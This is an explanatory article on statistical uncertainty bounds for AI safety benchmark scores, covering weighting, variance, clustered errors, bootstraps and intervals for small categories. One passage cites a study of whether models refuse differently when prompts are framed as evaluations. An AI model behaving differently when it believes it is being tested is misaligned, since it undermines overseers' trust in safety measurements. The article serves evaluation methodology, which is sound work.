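# Uncertainty bounds for AI safety scores by category, domain and total

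## What is a safety score at each level, and what does it estimate?

An AI safety evaluation measures how often an AI model behaves unsafely. The testers give the model a set of prompts or tasks, a grader (a person or another model) labels each response safe or unsafe, and the testers report the share that was unsafe. Large evaluations usually group their prompts by type of harm, such as fraud, self-harm or weapons, and report a number for each type as well as one for the whole test. These numbers come from a limited set of prompts, and another set, or a second run of the same set, would probably have given somewhat different ones. An uncertainty bound describes how far a reported number may be from the quantity it estimates, so whoever computes the bound must first define that quantity, which statisticians call the estimand. A test that reports at several levels has several possible estimands.

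### Items, categories, domains and totals

An item is one test prompt or task, and its outcome is either a failure (the model behaved unsafely) or not. A category is a group of items, a domain is a group of categories, and the total covers the whole evaluation. The failure rate at any level is the share of items at that level on which the model failed. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark with this structure, run by the nonprofit MLCommons, that has 12 hazard categories in three groups (physical, nonphysical and contextual).

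AILuminate counts each failure under the prompt's category, even when the response contains a different kind of harm. For example, if a prompt about defamation elicits help with a nonviolent crime, the failure counts under defamation. A category's failure rate is therefore the rate of unsafe responses to its prompts, which can differ from how often that kind of harm occurs.

Category j has nⱼ items and kⱼ failures, so its observed failure rate is rⱼ = kⱼ/nⱼ. A domain or total score is a weighted average of category rates, S = Σ wⱼrⱼ, where the weights wⱼ sum to 1. The choice of weights matters a good deal, as an invented evaluation with two domains, five categories and 1,000 items shows.

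| Category | Failures / items | Failure rate | Weight when items count equally | Weight when categories count equally | Weight when domains count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 20/400 | 5% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| A2 | 8/100 | 8% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 4/400 | 1% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.167 |
| B2 | 0/50 | 0% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.167 |
| B3 | 5/50 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.167 |
| Total | 37/1,000 | | 3.7% | 4.8% | 5.1% |

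The pooled average, in which every item counts equally, is 37/1,000 or 3.7%. The category average, in which every category counts equally, is (5 + 8 + 1 + 0 + 10)/5 = 4.8%. Averaging the categories within each domain (6.5% for A, 3.7% for B) and then averaging the two domains gives 5.1%. The same choice arises within a domain. B's failure rate is 1.8% if its items count equally and 3.7% if its categories do.

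All three averages are valid, and each gives the chance of a failure under a different way of picking an item at random. For the pooled average, someone picks an item from the whole test. For the category average, they pick a category and then an item within it. For the average of domains, they pick a domain, then a category, then an item. The averages differ here because the two largest categories, A1 and B1, have lower failure rates than A2 and B3.

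The weights can even reverse a comparison between models. For example, a revised model might fail on 12 items in A1 instead of 20, and on 10 in B3 instead of 5, with no other change. It would look safer by its pooled average, which falls to 3.4%, but less safe by its category average, which rises to 6.4%. This happens because every failure moves the pooled average by 0.1 percentage points, while a failure in B3 moves the category average by 0.4 points, eight times as much as one in A1.

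Pooling makes sense if the number of items in each category reflects how common or important that category is. Often it may reflect only which prompts were easy to write. Weighting categories equally avoids that problem, but the average then depends on where the test's designers drew the category boundaries. If they split B1 into two categories, each with 2 failures in 200 items, the category average would drop from 4.8% to 4.2% without any change in the responses or the pooled average.

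Published evaluations use both kinds of weighting. AILuminate's top-level grade pools all responses across the hazard categories. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) weights categories equally when it scores how the company's first open-weight model behaves as an agent. It averages the repeated runs of each scenario, then the scenarios within each harm category, then the categories. The choice of weighting matters much less when categories are the same size. The report's conversational test has 100 conversations in each of 15 categories, and its overall rate of 88.9% for refusing or redirecting harmful requests matches the simple mean of the 15 published category rates.

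### Four estimands behind one score

Even once the weights are chosen, the 3.7% could describe these 1,000 items, other items like them, other kinds of harm, or the model's behaviour with real users.

One possible target is the score on this fixed test. That score is exactly 3.7% if the model always gives the same response to the same prompt and the grader always gives the same label to the same response. But most deployed models choose their words partly at random, so an item can fail in one run and pass in the next. The estimand is then the weighted average of πᵢ over the items in the test, where πᵢ is the probability that the model fails item i in a given run. The only randomness is in the responses (and in the grader's labels, if those vary), so enough reruns can estimate this average to any desired precision. This is a sensible target for a developer who wants to know whether a recent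 change made the model worse on a standard test.

Most readers treat the items as examples and want to know the failure rate on new items from the same categories. If pⱼ is the average failure probability over the whole pool from which the items of category j came, the estimand is Σ wⱼpⱼ. The choice of items is then random, as well as the responses. Ghosh and colleagues describe their prompts as a sample from an infinite linguistic space, and that sample may happen to suit one system better than another. A thousand runs of B3's 50 items would measure the model's behaviour on those items very precisely, but would not reduce the uncertainty from having sampled only 50. People write test prompts rather than drawing them from an existing set, so in practice the pool is whatever the same writers would have produced under the same instructions.

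A wider claim covers categories that the test could have included but did not. Here the five categories are a sample from a population of kinds of harm, and the estimand is the average failure rate over that population. Variation between categories adds to the other sources of randomness and probably dominates them, because there are only five categories and their observed failure rates range from 0% to 10%. For this purpose the evaluation has closer to five observations than to a thousand, and another 10,000 items in the same categories would help little. Designers also do not choose categories at random. An MLCommons working group chose AILuminate's hazards by consensus, and version 1.0 leaves out bias, among others. A claim about untested categories therefore rests on the assumption that they resemble the tested ones.

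The last candidate is the rate in use, which is how often the model fails with its actual users. The estimand is Σ uⱼqⱼ, where uⱼ is the share of requests in use that fall in category j and qⱼ is the failure rate on those requests as users write them. Both the shares and the failure rates can differ from those in the test. If the test's category failure rates carried over exactly, a product whose harmful requests were 70% type B1, 20% A1, 5% A2, 4% B2 and 1% B3 would have a rate of 2.2%. The rate would be 7.4% for a product with 60% type B3 and 10% of each other type.

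Real traffic is at least this uneven. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes multiplying each category's failure rate by the prevalence of that category in real conversations. It uses refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of user conversations with chatbots. Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of the benchmark's requests for sexual content (80.6%) and for violence and extremism (84.8%). But sexual content made up 5.93% of WildChat queries and violence and extremism 0.79%, so failures on sexual content come to an estimated 1.15% of all queries, and failures on violence and extremism to 0.12%. (These figures follow the paper's appendix, where the arithmetic works; a table in its main text swaps the two categories.) These estimates are shares of all requests, while the benchmark's failure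 rates are shares of harmful requests, which is one reason a rate in use can look so much smaller than a benchmark score.

This correction adjusts the weights uⱼ but not qⱼ. It assumes that real requests in a category are as hard to handle as the benchmark's. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that WildChat is not a representative sample either. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert attacker who adapts to a specific model would get a substantially higher unsafe rate than their benchmark shows. Some of the uncertainty about real use is sampling error in the traffic data and the test. The rest comes from a possible difference between the population of test prompts and that of real requests, which a larger sample of test prompts does not reduce.

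Grader error affects all four estimands whenever the score is meant to measure actual unsafe behaviour rather than what a particular grader labels unsafe.

### Kinds of interval

The range around a score can be any of several things, which are easy to confuse because they often look alike. Category B3, used here as an example, has 5 failures in 50 items, and its score estimates the failure rate on new items.

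A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the estimand at least 95% of the time over many repetitions of the whole evaluation, if its assumptions hold. For B3, the exact binomial method gives an interval of roughly 3% to 22%. The 95% describes how often the procedure produces an interval containing the true rate. It is not the probability that the true rate lies between 3% and 22%, because the true rate is a fixed number.

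A credible interval is a range that contains the failure rate with a stated probability. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each failure rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the updated distribution. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible before the test, the interval for B3 is about 4% to 21%. With a reasonable prior and enough data, intervals made this way often contain the true rate in close to 95% of repeated evaluations, but this is not guaranteed.

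A prediction interval gives a range for a future observation, not for the underlying failure rate. Suppose the testers write another 50 items for B3 and want to know how many failures to expect. With the same prior, a 95% prediction interval runs from 1 to 13 failures, or 2% to 26% of the batch. It is wider than the credible interval because it also includes the chance variation in the new batch. It assumes that the new items are like the old ones, or more precisely that the observations are exchangeable (reordering them does not change their joint distribution).

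Coverage is the probability, over repetitions of the procedure, that an interval contains its target. Coverage of 95% across an evaluation can be an average of categories where the intervals nearly always contain their targets and categories where they often miss them, so it does not guarantee 95% coverage in every category.

Coverage also depends on which quantity the interval is meant to estimate. If the model and grader are deterministic, a zero-width interval at 3.7% has perfect coverage of the score on the fixed test, but it would be almost useless as an interval for the rate on fresh items.

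### How published evaluations report uncertainty

Most safety benchmarks do not use any of these intervals. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which they found by searching the main machine-learning, language-processing and AI-ethics venues, along with preprints, for papers whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and a safety term such as "alignment", "fairness" or "red teaming", then filtering the results by hand. Two authors coded 10 benchmarks as a pilot and compared their labels. The team then revised its rules and divided the full set among all the authors, with a second author checking each assignment. For uncertainty, they recorded whether a benchmark specified a probability model, treated observed frequencies as probabilities, or quantified its uncertainty in any form, such as confidence intervals or disagreement between evaluators.

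The paper found that 166 benchmarks (79%) used the proportion of a binary outcome as their main or only metric. These proportions were typically point estimates without confidence intervals, though the paper gives no count for this. Nearly all benchmarks (198, or 94%) included some acknowledgement of uncertainty, but it was usually a disclaimer. Practical steps mostly addressed the reliability of the grading, through voting schemes and measures of agreement between annotators. A few benchmarks gave 95% confidence intervals or worst-case bounds, and only limited work repeated the runs or varied the prompts. Most benchmarks (186, or 89%) were based on fixed, predefined data.

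The percentages also deserve some caution, because the benchmarks are not a random sample. The team kept adding benchmarks until new ones stopped showing new patterns, which seemed to happen at about 160, and continued to 210 to confirm it. This is a good way to find out what practices exist, but it is less reliable for measuring how common they are. The team calls the counts indicative. The broad finding that disclaimers are common and intervals much less so probably still holds.

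AILuminate reports more about its uncertainty than most benchmarks do. Ghosh and colleagues name three major sources (the sampling of prompts, errors by the automated evaluator and variation in the responses) and judge the evaluator's errors to be the largest. They compute an upper and a lower score from the evaluator's rates of false "safe" and false "unsafe" labels, and acknowledge that the band between them can span several grades. Because the band leaves out the other two sources, it is not a confidence interval for the rate on new prompts, and it could be narrow even for a category with very few prompts.

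Every grade except the top one depends on the ratio of a system's failure rate to that of a reference system. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good", and a ratio from 1.5 up to 3 earns "Fair". If the reference has a failure rate of 2.5%, the invented evaluation's 37 failures in 1,000 give a ratio of 1.48 and a grade of "Good", but one more failure would raise the ratio to 1.52 and lower the grade to "Fair". The reference's score is also an estimate, although errors that the evaluator makes in the same direction for both systems partly cancel in the ratio.

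Developers differ in whether they report uncertainty, sometimes within one document. Reflection AI gives 95% intervals for its audits of loss-of-control behaviour, but not for its refusal rates by harm category. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a ± figure for most of its safety results. On harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages, the model without a system prompt gave a harmless response 96.34% of the time (± 0.16%). In multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, it responded appropriately 69% of the time (± 9%). The ± figures show how much greater the uncertainty is at category level. Anthropic also warns readers not to compare the multi-turn scores across categories, because each risk area has its own grading rubric. Averaging those scores seems to raise the same problem.

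The card's child-safety results show that the ± format works poorly for rates near 0% or 100%. Claude Opus 5 has a harmless rate of 100.00% on single-turn harmful requests, with no ±, although a perfect record on a finite test still leaves some uncertainty. Claude Fable 5, in the same table, refused 0.12% of harmless requests (± 0.15%), a range that extends below zero. Neither the tables nor their captions define the ±. If it is one standard error, the usual measure of how much an estimate varies from sample to sample, then a 95% interval would be about twice as wide as the range shown, which readers would naturally take to be the 95% interval.

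## How does sampling error carry up from items to categories to the total?

Suppose the target is the failure rate on new items from the same five categories. The categories and weights are then fixed, while the items and responses are random. Each category's rate has its own error, and the weights determine how much it contributes to the error in the domain and the total.

### Adding up the category errors

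If the items in category j are independent draws and the model answers each one once, the variance of the observed failure rate is approximately

Var(rⱼ) = rⱼ(1 − rⱼ)/nⱼ.

The square root of the variance is the standard error. It is 1.1 percentage points for A1 (5% of 400 items) and 4.2 points for B3 (10% of 50 items). In a weighted score S = Σ wⱼrⱼ, multiplying a rate by wⱼ multiplies its variance by wⱼ², and the variances of independent quantities add, so

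Var(S) = Σ wⱼ² Var(rⱼ).

An approximate 95% interval is S ± 1.96 standard errors. For the invented evaluation, this gives:

| Level | Pooled average | Category average |
|---|---|---|
| Domain A | 5.6% ± 2.0 | 6.5% ± 2.9 |
| Domain B | 1.8% ± 1.1 | 3.7% ± 2.8 |
| Total | 3.7% ± 1.2 | 4.8% ± 2.0 |

The approximation is poor for small categories and for rates near zero. For example, it gives B2 a variance of zero because none of its 50 items failed.

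The total has a narrower interval than most of the domains because independent errors partly cancel. Averaging the half-widths ignores this and gives too wide an interval for the total. The pooled half-widths for A and B average 1.6 points, but the half-width for the total is 1.2.

The category average is less certain than the pooled average, although both use the same 1,000 responses, because it gives more weight to the small categories, whose rates are the least precise. B3's weight rises from 0.05 to 0.20, which multiplies its contribution to the variance by 16. B3 accounts for 13% of the variance of the pooled average and 67% of the variance of the category average. Another 100 items in B3, failing at the same rate, would cut the half-width of the category average from 2.0 to 1.5 points, while another 100 items in A1 would leave it at about 2.0. With 200 items in every category, the half-width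 would have been 1.3 points.

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 language models for use in the German public sector, mostly on ability rather than safety. The median width of their 95% intervals was 0.015 for summarisation, 0.028 for question answering and 0.037 for topic extraction, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the average of the three tasks it was 0.016, which matches the formula for three independent errors with equal weights: √(0.015² + 0.028² + 0.037²)/3 ≈ 0.016.

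### When categories share their errors

If the errors in different categories are not independent, the variance has a second term:

Var(S) = Σ wⱼ² Var(rⱼ) + 2 Σ wⱼwₖ Cov(rⱼ, rₖ),

where the second sum runs over every pair of categories. A positive covariance means that the same accident of sampling tends to push both rates up or both down. This can happen if the testers adapt one set of jailbreak templates to every category, because an unusually effective template then raises all the rates together. It can also happen if they score one conversation under several categories.

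A model that is generally bad at refusing will have high failure rates in every category, but this is not sampling covariance, because a fresh set of items would show the same weakness. If the testers wrote each category's items separately, it seems reasonable to assume the sampling covariance is zero.

Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, give a convenient formula for the cost of assuming independence wrongly. Let R be the width of the correct interval divided by the width of the interval that ignores covariance. Then

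R² = 1 + (p_eff − 1)ρ̄,

where ρ̄ is an average of the correlations between components, weighted by how much each pair matters to the score. The other term, p_eff, is an effective number of components. If dⱼ is the weight of component j times its standard error, then p_eff = (Σ dⱼ)²/Σ dⱼ². It equals the actual number of components if they all contribute equally, and 1 if a single component contributes everything.

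For the category average in the invented evaluation, p_eff is 2.7 rather than 5, because B3 and A2 contribute most of the error. If every pair of categories had a correlation of 0.2, R would be 1.16 and the half-width would rise from 2.0 to 2.4 points. With perfect correlation, the half-width would be 3.3 points.

The compliance score that Sokolov and his coauthors study combines measures of a model's accuracy, explainability and robustness, all computed on the same test sample. In one application, they computed the score for two credit-scoring models on the same 300 loan applicants and multiplied the results as if the models formed a chain, which gave 0.827. The two scores had a correlation of 0.71, and the 95% interval that accounted for this correlation ran from 0.787 to 0.867. Assuming independence gave an interval of 0.796 to 0.857, which is 23.6% narrower. If the required score were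 0.79, the chain would pass under the narrower interval, but the result would be undecided under the wider one because it contains 0.79.

The other application was a simulated AI agent with one check before each action and another after it. The correlation was 0.31, and the interval that assumed independence was 11.0% too narrow.

Assuming independence can also make intervals too wide. When Sokolov and colleagues built the credit scores from whole curves of accuracy, explainability and robustness, the assumption changed the width by between −1.3% and +3.1%, mostly widening the intervals slightly. Some of the correlations had become negative, and they depended on how the researchers disturbed the inputs when measuring robustness. In a separate simulation with known true values, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 80.2% to 99.8% of the time when they ignored the dependence, and 94.1%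 to 97.1% of the time when they kept it. None of this data comes from safety tests of language models, so the percentages may not carry over, but the formula applies to any weighted average.

### Different items and repeated runs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance within a category into two parts. If the testers run each of n items K times, and πᵢ is again the probability of a failure on item i in one run, the variance of the observed failure rate is

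Var(r) = [Var(π) + E(π(1 − π))/K]/n.

The first term is the variance between items and the second is the average variance between runs of the same item. More runs reduce only the second term, while more items reduce both.

Running each item once is not enough to estimate how large the two parts are. A1's 20 failures in 400 are compatible with any of the situations below, and the value of repeated runs differs greatly between them. The last three columns give the half-width of the 95% interval for new items, in percentage points.

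| What might be true of A1 | 1 run per item | 5 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of items always fail, the rest never | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 10% of items fail half the time, the rest never | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Every item fails 5% of the time | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Five runs of 400 items require 2,000 responses. If the testers instead wrote 2,000 different items and ran each once, the half-width would be 1.0 in all three cases. So for the same number of responses, new items never give a larger half-width than repeated runs, though they may cost a lot more to write.

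For the score on this fixed test, the first term disappears. In the middle row of the table, five runs would then reduce the half-width from 1.5 to 0.7 points.

Repeated runs also show the chance of at least one failure in several attempts, which the average rate does not show. This chance matters when an attacker can try again. With five attempts per item, it is 5% in the first row, 10% in the second and 23% in the third. Testers have to calculate it for each item and then average the results, because applying the formula 1 − (1 − p)⁵ to the overall rate of 5% would give 23% in every row.

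Refusals vary between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single responses from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, with the majority label over 20 runs at various random seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is). A single run agreed with the majority 92.5% of the time, and three runs agreed 95% of the time. But a failure rate depends on how often each item fails, which the majority label doesn't show. An item that fails in 8 runs out of 20 has a safe majority label but still contributes 0.4 of a failure to the average.

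Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the variation between runs, unless the model at that temperature is the object of study. In his example, items have success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and at temperature zero each probability becomes 0 or 1. This eliminates the variance between runs but triples the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4. More runs at the original temperature would have reduced the total variance by up to two-thirds. Changing the temperature can also change the average, in which case the result is more repeatable but no longer estimates the rate the testers wanted to measure.

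Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the same formula for AI agents that attempt each task several times. With M tasks, they write it as

Var(p̄) = (τ² + E[σ²])/M,

where p̄ is the average success rate, τ² is the variance of the true success probabilities across tasks, and σ² is the variance of one task's observed rate, which shrinks as the number of runs grows. They illustrate it with 20 simulated tasks and 20 runs of each. The average success rate was 0.48, with a standard error of 0.073. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gave 0.025, about a third as much. Further runs made this second figure smaller still, although the simulation never had more than 20 tasks.

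They then applied the framework to a version of Qwen-3.8-27b before and after further training, using five business scenarios with about 100 tasks each. In the booking scenario, the success rate rose from 0.534 (standard error 0.033) to 0.627 (0.035). Across the five scenarios, the gains ranged from 0.039 to 0.145, with standard errors between 0.008 and 0.012.

These last errors would suit a claim about the gain on the tasks tested, but they look too small for a claim about other booking or retail tasks. If each task had 20 runs, variation between runs would by itself produce the published errors, about 0.011 for the booking scenario and 0.008 for retail. The errors therefore seem to leave out differences between tasks in how much the training helped.

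### Related prompts

So far we have treated the items within a category as independent. But test writers often produce items in families, for example by rewording one harmful request several times. A model that complies with one version will probably comply with others, so five versions provide less information than five unrelated requests. Such a family is a cluster, and so is a set of repeated runs of one item.

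The clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them:

SE²(clustered) = (1/n²) Σ_c (Σ_{i in c} (sᵢ − s̄))².

Here sᵢ is 1 if item i failed and 0 if it passed, s̄ is the overall failure rate, and the outer sum runs over clusters. If several items in a cluster fail together, their deviations add up before they are squared. If the items within clusters are uncorrelated, the result is close to the ordinary standard error, and if they always agree, each cluster counts as one observation.

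Suppose A1's 400 items are 80 requests with five versions of each, and the 20 failures come from only six requests. Two of these fail in all five versions, two in three versions and two in two versions. The average request has 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 failures, so the deviations are 4.75, 2.75 and 1.75 for the three pairs and −0.25 for the other 74 requests. The squared deviations sum to 71, and dividing by 400² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.1 points. The ordinary formula gives 1.1. The 95% interval for A1 is therefore 5% ± 4.1 instead of 5% ± 2.1.

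The effect on the higher-level averages again depends on the weights. The half-width of the pooled average rises from 1.2 to 1.8 points because A1 has 40% of the weight. The half-width of the category average rises only from 2.0 to 2.1 points because most of its error comes from B3 and A2.

A rougher method multiplies the variance calculated under independence by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average cluster size and ρ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. In the example, the variance is 3.7 times as large, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.68, and the 400 items give about as much precision as 107 independent ones. The design effect is useful for planning, when testers can guess the correlation but have no results yet.

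Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three capability tests, using Anthropic models. For DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 and the ordinary one 0.44, a ratio of 3.05. For MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages, the ratio was 1.88. For RACE-H, another reading test, it was 1.10. The ratio for a safety test could fall inside or outside this range, depending on how much its prompts have in common. Outsiders can calculate it only if the developer publishes which items belong together.

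Published safety results sometimes omit the counts needed to calculate a rate per response. For the Claude 2 model card, Anthropic tested 328 prompts with five responses each, and on four prompts the model gave at least one response that was judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses this result to calculate an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But a user receives a single response, and calculating the rate per response requires the number of harmful responses among all 1,640, which the card does not give. Even with that number, the responses could not be treated as independent, because about half of the responses to one of the four prompts were harmful.

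Clustered standard errors need a fair number of clusters to be reliable. In the example, six requests out of 80 determine almost the whole estimate. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) ran 840 trials on only 20 items to test whether presenting a prompt as part of an evaluation affected refusals differently in base and instruction-tuned models. The clustered formula gave a p-value of 0.050, while a bootstrap that resampled items gave 0.062. The difference is small, but it falls at the conventional 0.05 threshold. The study treated the clustered analysis as a secondary check and planned to make it the main one only with at least 480 items.

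### Comparing two models on the same items

Developers often want to know whether a new version of a model is safer than the old one. If both versions answer the same items, the difficulty of the items affects both scores and largely cancels in the difference. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by calculating the difference dᵢ on each item and finding the standard error of the average difference. In terms of the two models' scores,

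Var(paired difference) = [Var(s_new) + Var(s_old) − 2 Cov(s_new, s_old)]/n.

An unpaired comparison omits the covariance. Its interval is too wide if the models tend to fail on the same items.

Suppose the old model fails 20 of A1's 400 items and the new one fails 12, with 10 items failed by both. Then only the old model fails 10 items, and only the new one fails 2. The failure rate has fallen by 2.0 points. The paired 95% interval is ± 1.7 points, which excludes zero, while the unpaired interval is ± 2.7, which does not. With so few items in disagreement, an exact test is safer than either interval. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.039, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 if each disagreement were equally likely to go either way. If the two models had failed entirely different items, pairing would not have narrowed the interval.

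The difference between two totals is Σ wⱼdⱼ, where dⱼ is now the average difference in category j, so the same formula as before combines the categories' paired variances into the variance of that difference. If the items come in clusters, the differences also need clustered standard errors.

Repeated runs tend to be more useful for comparisons than for single scores. Pairing removes much of the variation between items but none of the variation between runs, since the two models' random choices are unrelated. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) measured both kinds of variation across many pairs of models and found that variation between runs was typically the larger source of noise in paired comparisons. Miller calculates that, for a hypothetical test with 198 questions, going from one run to ten would reduce the smallest reliably detectable difference from about 13 percentage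 points to under 8.

Paired analysis needs results for individual items, but developers often publish only totals. In *evalci*, a software library for these calculations, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. He had to use an unpaired test, and after correcting for multiple comparisons he could not distinguish the models in three of the eight adjacently ranked pairs. Item-level results might have made some of those three differences clear.

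### Bootstraps

Formulas become awkward when a score has many levels or is not a simple average. The bootstrap replaces them with simulation. It treats the observed data as a stand-in for the population, draws new samples from it, and looks at how much the score varies between them. For the invented evaluation, an item bootstrap works as follows:

1. Within each category, draw as many items as the category has, with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all. Keep all the runs of an item together.
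2. Calculate the category rates, and from them the domain and total scores, using the original weights.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. For each score, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the simulated values as a 95% interval.

Each bootstrap round computes every score from the same simulated data, so the bootstrap also shows how errors at different levels are correlated. For a plain average of independent items, it gives almost the same interval as the formula, and Miller considers it unnecessary there. Like the formula, it estimates zero sampling error for B2, because every new sample drawn from 50 passes contains 50 passes.

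A cluster bootstrap resamples whole clusters. In the A1 example, it would draw 80 requests with replacement from the 80, each with its five versions. If clusters span categories because each template appears in all of them, each draw has to include the template's items from every category, or the covariance between categories will be lost. A hierarchical bootstrap also resamples at lower levels, such as items within the chosen clusters and runs within the chosen items.

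The choice of what to draw determines what the interval is about:

| Bootstrap | What it draws again | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Runs of each item | The items, categories and weights |
| Item | Items, with all their runs | The categories and weights |
| Cluster | Clusters, with all their items and runs | The categories and weights |
| Hierarchical | Clusters, then the levels below them | Any level it does not draw again |

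A bootstrap that resamples runs gives correct bounds for the score on a fixed test, but those bounds are much too narrow for a claim about new items. Resampling the categories would be appropriate only if they were a random sample of kinds of harm.

In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice can matter. Their benchmark tests whether AI agents can operate 15 mobile apps. Each app has multiple scenarios, such as sending money to a contact, and each scenario can appear in many configurations with different data, visual themes and starting screens. The agent attempts each configuration several times. The overall score is the average of the 15 app success rates, so the apps correspond to categories. Their hierarchical bootstrap holds the apps fixed because the designers chose them deliberately. Within each app, it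 draws scenarios, then configurations within each scenario, then attempts within each configuration.

To test it, they simulated a benchmark with known true success rates and set the amount of variation to match real results. It had 15 apps, 8 scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and 3 attempts at each. They repeated the simulated evaluation 200 times and counted how often the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score. Resampling only the attempts produced intervals that contained it 17% of the time. Resampling configurations as well raised this to 56%, and adding scenarios raised it to 95%. The benchmark had 9,720 attempts but only 120 scenarios, and scenarios differed far more in difficulty than configurations did, so a method that ignored the choice of scenarios missed most of the uncertainty.

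The 17% figure depends on those settings. In another simulation by D'Oro and colleagues, with much smaller differences between scenarios, drawing only the attempts gave 60% coverage. The full hierarchical bootstrap gave 100%, which suggests that its intervals were wider than necessary. One likely reason is that chance in the attempts already accounts for some of the variation in observed success rates between scenarios, so drawing both scenarios and attempts counts some of that chance twice. With a reasonably large number of scenarios, drawing whole scenarios with all their attempts avoids the double counting.

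## How should categories with few items or no failures be bounded, singly and together?

Category B2 had no failures in 50 items. The interval from the previous section, r ± 1.96√(r(1 − r)/n), known as the normal or Wald interval, then becomes 0 ± 0, which would rule out any failures on requests of this kind. But a model that fails on 5% of such requests would still get through 50 of them without a failure about one time in 13, because 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077. Small categories therefore need other intervals. When a test has many small categories, some will also look unusually good or bad by chance.

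### Intervals for one category

The normal interval has zero width here because it takes its standard error from the observed rate. The Wilson interval takes it from the true rate instead. It contains every rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With k failures in n items and z = 1.96, its limits are

[k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²).

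With no failures, this runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²), which is 7.1% for B2.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, the exact binomial interval of the first section, avoids the normal approximation altogether. Its upper limit p_U is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its lower limit p_L is the rate at which k or more would:

Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n,i) p_Uⁱ(1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025 and Σ_{i=k}^{n} C(n,i) p_Lⁱ(1 − p_L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025.

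With no failures, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

The Bayesian credible interval from the first section uses a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally plausible at the start. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution.

| Category | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
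| A1 (20/400) | 2.9–7.1% | 3.3–7.6% | 3.1–7.6% | 3.3–7.6% |
| B1 (4/400) | 0.0–2.0% | 0.4–2.5% | 0.3–2.5% | 0.4–2.5% |
| B3 (5/50) | 1.7–18.3% | 4.3–21.4% | 3.3–21.8% | 4.4–21.4% |
| B2 (0/50) | 0–0% | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% | 0.05–7.0% |

A1 and B1 have the same number of items, but the normal interval is much worse for B1 relative to the rate, with an upper limit that is a fifth too low. A large category with few failures can therefore need these methods as much as a small one does.

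A safety claim usually depends only on the upper limit, so the whole 5% chance of error can reasonably go on that side. After n items without a failure, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a run of n items would have a 5% chance of showing no failures. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 5.8% for B2. The quick approximation 3/n gives 6%.

The same equation gives how many items testers need to support a claim. To claim a failure rate below 1%, they need 299 items with no failures, 473 with one failure or 628 with two. To claim a rate below 0.1%, they need 2,995 items with no failures.

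### Coverage at low failure rates

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared these methods by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal interval for large samples.) They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000 datasets. They counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate, at nominal levels from 80% to 99.5%.

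The normal and bootstrap intervals both contained the true rate less often than their nominal level, and far less often in the smallest datasets. Even with 100 items, nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to the nominal level at every dataset size, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and his coauthors therefore recommend Wilson or Beta intervals. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) had already found the normal interval's coverage erratic and the textbook rules about when to trust it misleading. For small samples, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Beta interval with the Jeffreys prior, which replaces each 1 in the Beta formula with ½.

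These recommendations need some adjustment for safety tests. In the main simulation by Bowyer and colleagues, only about one true rate in 20 was below 5%, whereas most categories in a safety test of a well-trained model may be. With 50 items, it is possible to calculate the coverage of each method exactly:

| Nominal 95% method, 50 items | Coverage if the true rate is 1% | Coverage if it is 5% |
|---|---|---|
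| Normal | 39% | 92% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 39% | 91% |
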